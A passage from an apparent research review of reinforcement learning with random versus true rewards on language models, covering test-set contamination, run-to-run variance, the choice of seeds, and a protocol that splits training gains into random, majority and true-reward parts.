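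One interpretation is that the gain from random rewards measures "reachability", meaning how much a model can improve under a given kind and amount of training. Early in pretraining, neither true nor random rewards helped OLMo-2 with arithmetic. By the end of pretraining, true rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. At the first checkpoint after pretraining, random rewards on freshly sampled responses gave a mean gain of 26.8 points, because four of the eight runs ended with accuracy between 59.0% and 77.5%.

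However, the mean gain varied widely across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points at only three. Some of this variation is sampling error. If the four successful runs at the first checkpoint averaged 68%, the other four averaged about 13%, and the mean of all eight has a standard error of roughly 10 points.

Mao and colleagues also prove that independent random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. If nothing else in training uses the correct answers, changing the answer key does not change the probability of any sequence of updates. Picking the run with the best test score uses the answer key to select a result, and reporting the mean over runs avoids this selection.

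### Leaked test questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen gains to contamination, meaning that test questions or their solutions were in the model's training data. On this account, training on random rewards makes the model reproduce memorised solutions more often. One way to check for contamination is to give a model the first part of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word.

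Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems are consistent with this. Random rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' release. True rewards still had a clear advantage over random ones there. The evidence is limited because both tests are small, and AIME 2025 may also differ from the pretraining data in ways unrelated to leakage.

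*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that it associates with a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. To find leaked questions, it selects those that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes that leakage explains the change, but random drift also turns some wrong answers into right ones, especially when the model's accuracy on a question is near 50%, so the selected questions may not have leaked.

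Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise reports that spurious rewards work without contamination if the model is already strong at the task. Contamination may still account for part of the gains on MATH-500.

Other evidence against contamination is weaker. Chen and colleagues present the distilled Llama model as uncontaminated in one place, but elsewhere they write that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. They also argue that their training problems do not overlap with Qwen's because the source collections have different names. But Qwen's sources include NuminaMath, from which Shao and colleagues took their AMC and AIME test problems, and Chen and colleagues' training set also contains AMC and AIME problems. Even if the training problems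 did not overlap, test questions could still have leaked.

### Designing a random-reward control

A random-reward run is a useful control for ordinary training because it shows how much a score changes when the reward contains no information. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend including such runs and testing several model families. The OLMo results suggest that outcomes can also differ between checkpoints of the same model.

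The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary. With a standard deviation of 30 points, about what the eight OLMo runs above imply, 36 runs reduce the standard error of the mean to 5 points. Four runs leave it at 15 points, so they can't reliably detect even a 20-point gain.

Reporting only the best run makes noise look like learning. If changes in accuracy are normally distributed across runs, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 16 runs gains about 18 points on average. Researchers should therefore report the mean and the individual results alongside the best run, and choose the stopping point without looking at test scores.

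A comparison between algorithms also needs the same number of updates, learning rate and response limit, because otherwise a flat curve may only reflect a shorter random walk. The mix of rewards within groups should match too. With a fair coin, nearly every group of 16 contains both rewards, while true rewards often make a group all successes or all failures, which gives no update. Shuffling the true rewards among the responses in each group would keep the same set of weights while removing their connection to correctness.

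Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, proposes a protocol for dividing up the gain from training. It compares four versions of a model: one without training, one trained on random rewards, one rewarded for agreeing with the group's majority answer, and one trained on true rewards. The total gain is then the sum of three differences:

(random − untrained) + (majority − random) + (true − majority)

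The second difference measures the benefit of reinforcing answers the model already tends to give, and the third measures the additional benefit of knowing which answers are correct. The true-reward score minus the random-reward score includes both benefits. The table applies the protocol to Gao's small experiments and to Shao and colleagues' results, with accuracy in per cent and differences in points.

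| Model | Untrained | Random − untrained | Majority − random | True − majority | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gao | 44.0 | 0 | +4.0 | +10.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Gao | 50.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | +6.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shao and colleagues | 49.4 | +21.4 | +5.7 | +2.0 | 78.5 |

Gao concludes that random rewards do nothing, which also held in a simplified simulation. The language-model runs are too small to establish this more generally. They lasted 80 steps and used 50 test problems, so each problem is worth 2 points and each score has a standard error of about 7. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost three-quarters of the total gain appeared with random rewards. (Shao and colleagues took their majority answers from the untrained model, whereas Gao recalculated them for each group during training.)

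The three differences always add up to the total, but they don't identify separate causes. A gain of 21.4 points under random rewards does not mean that the same process produced 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained under true rewards. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made code more common, while true rewards eventually made it less common, so the two runs must have gained part of their accuracy in different ways.
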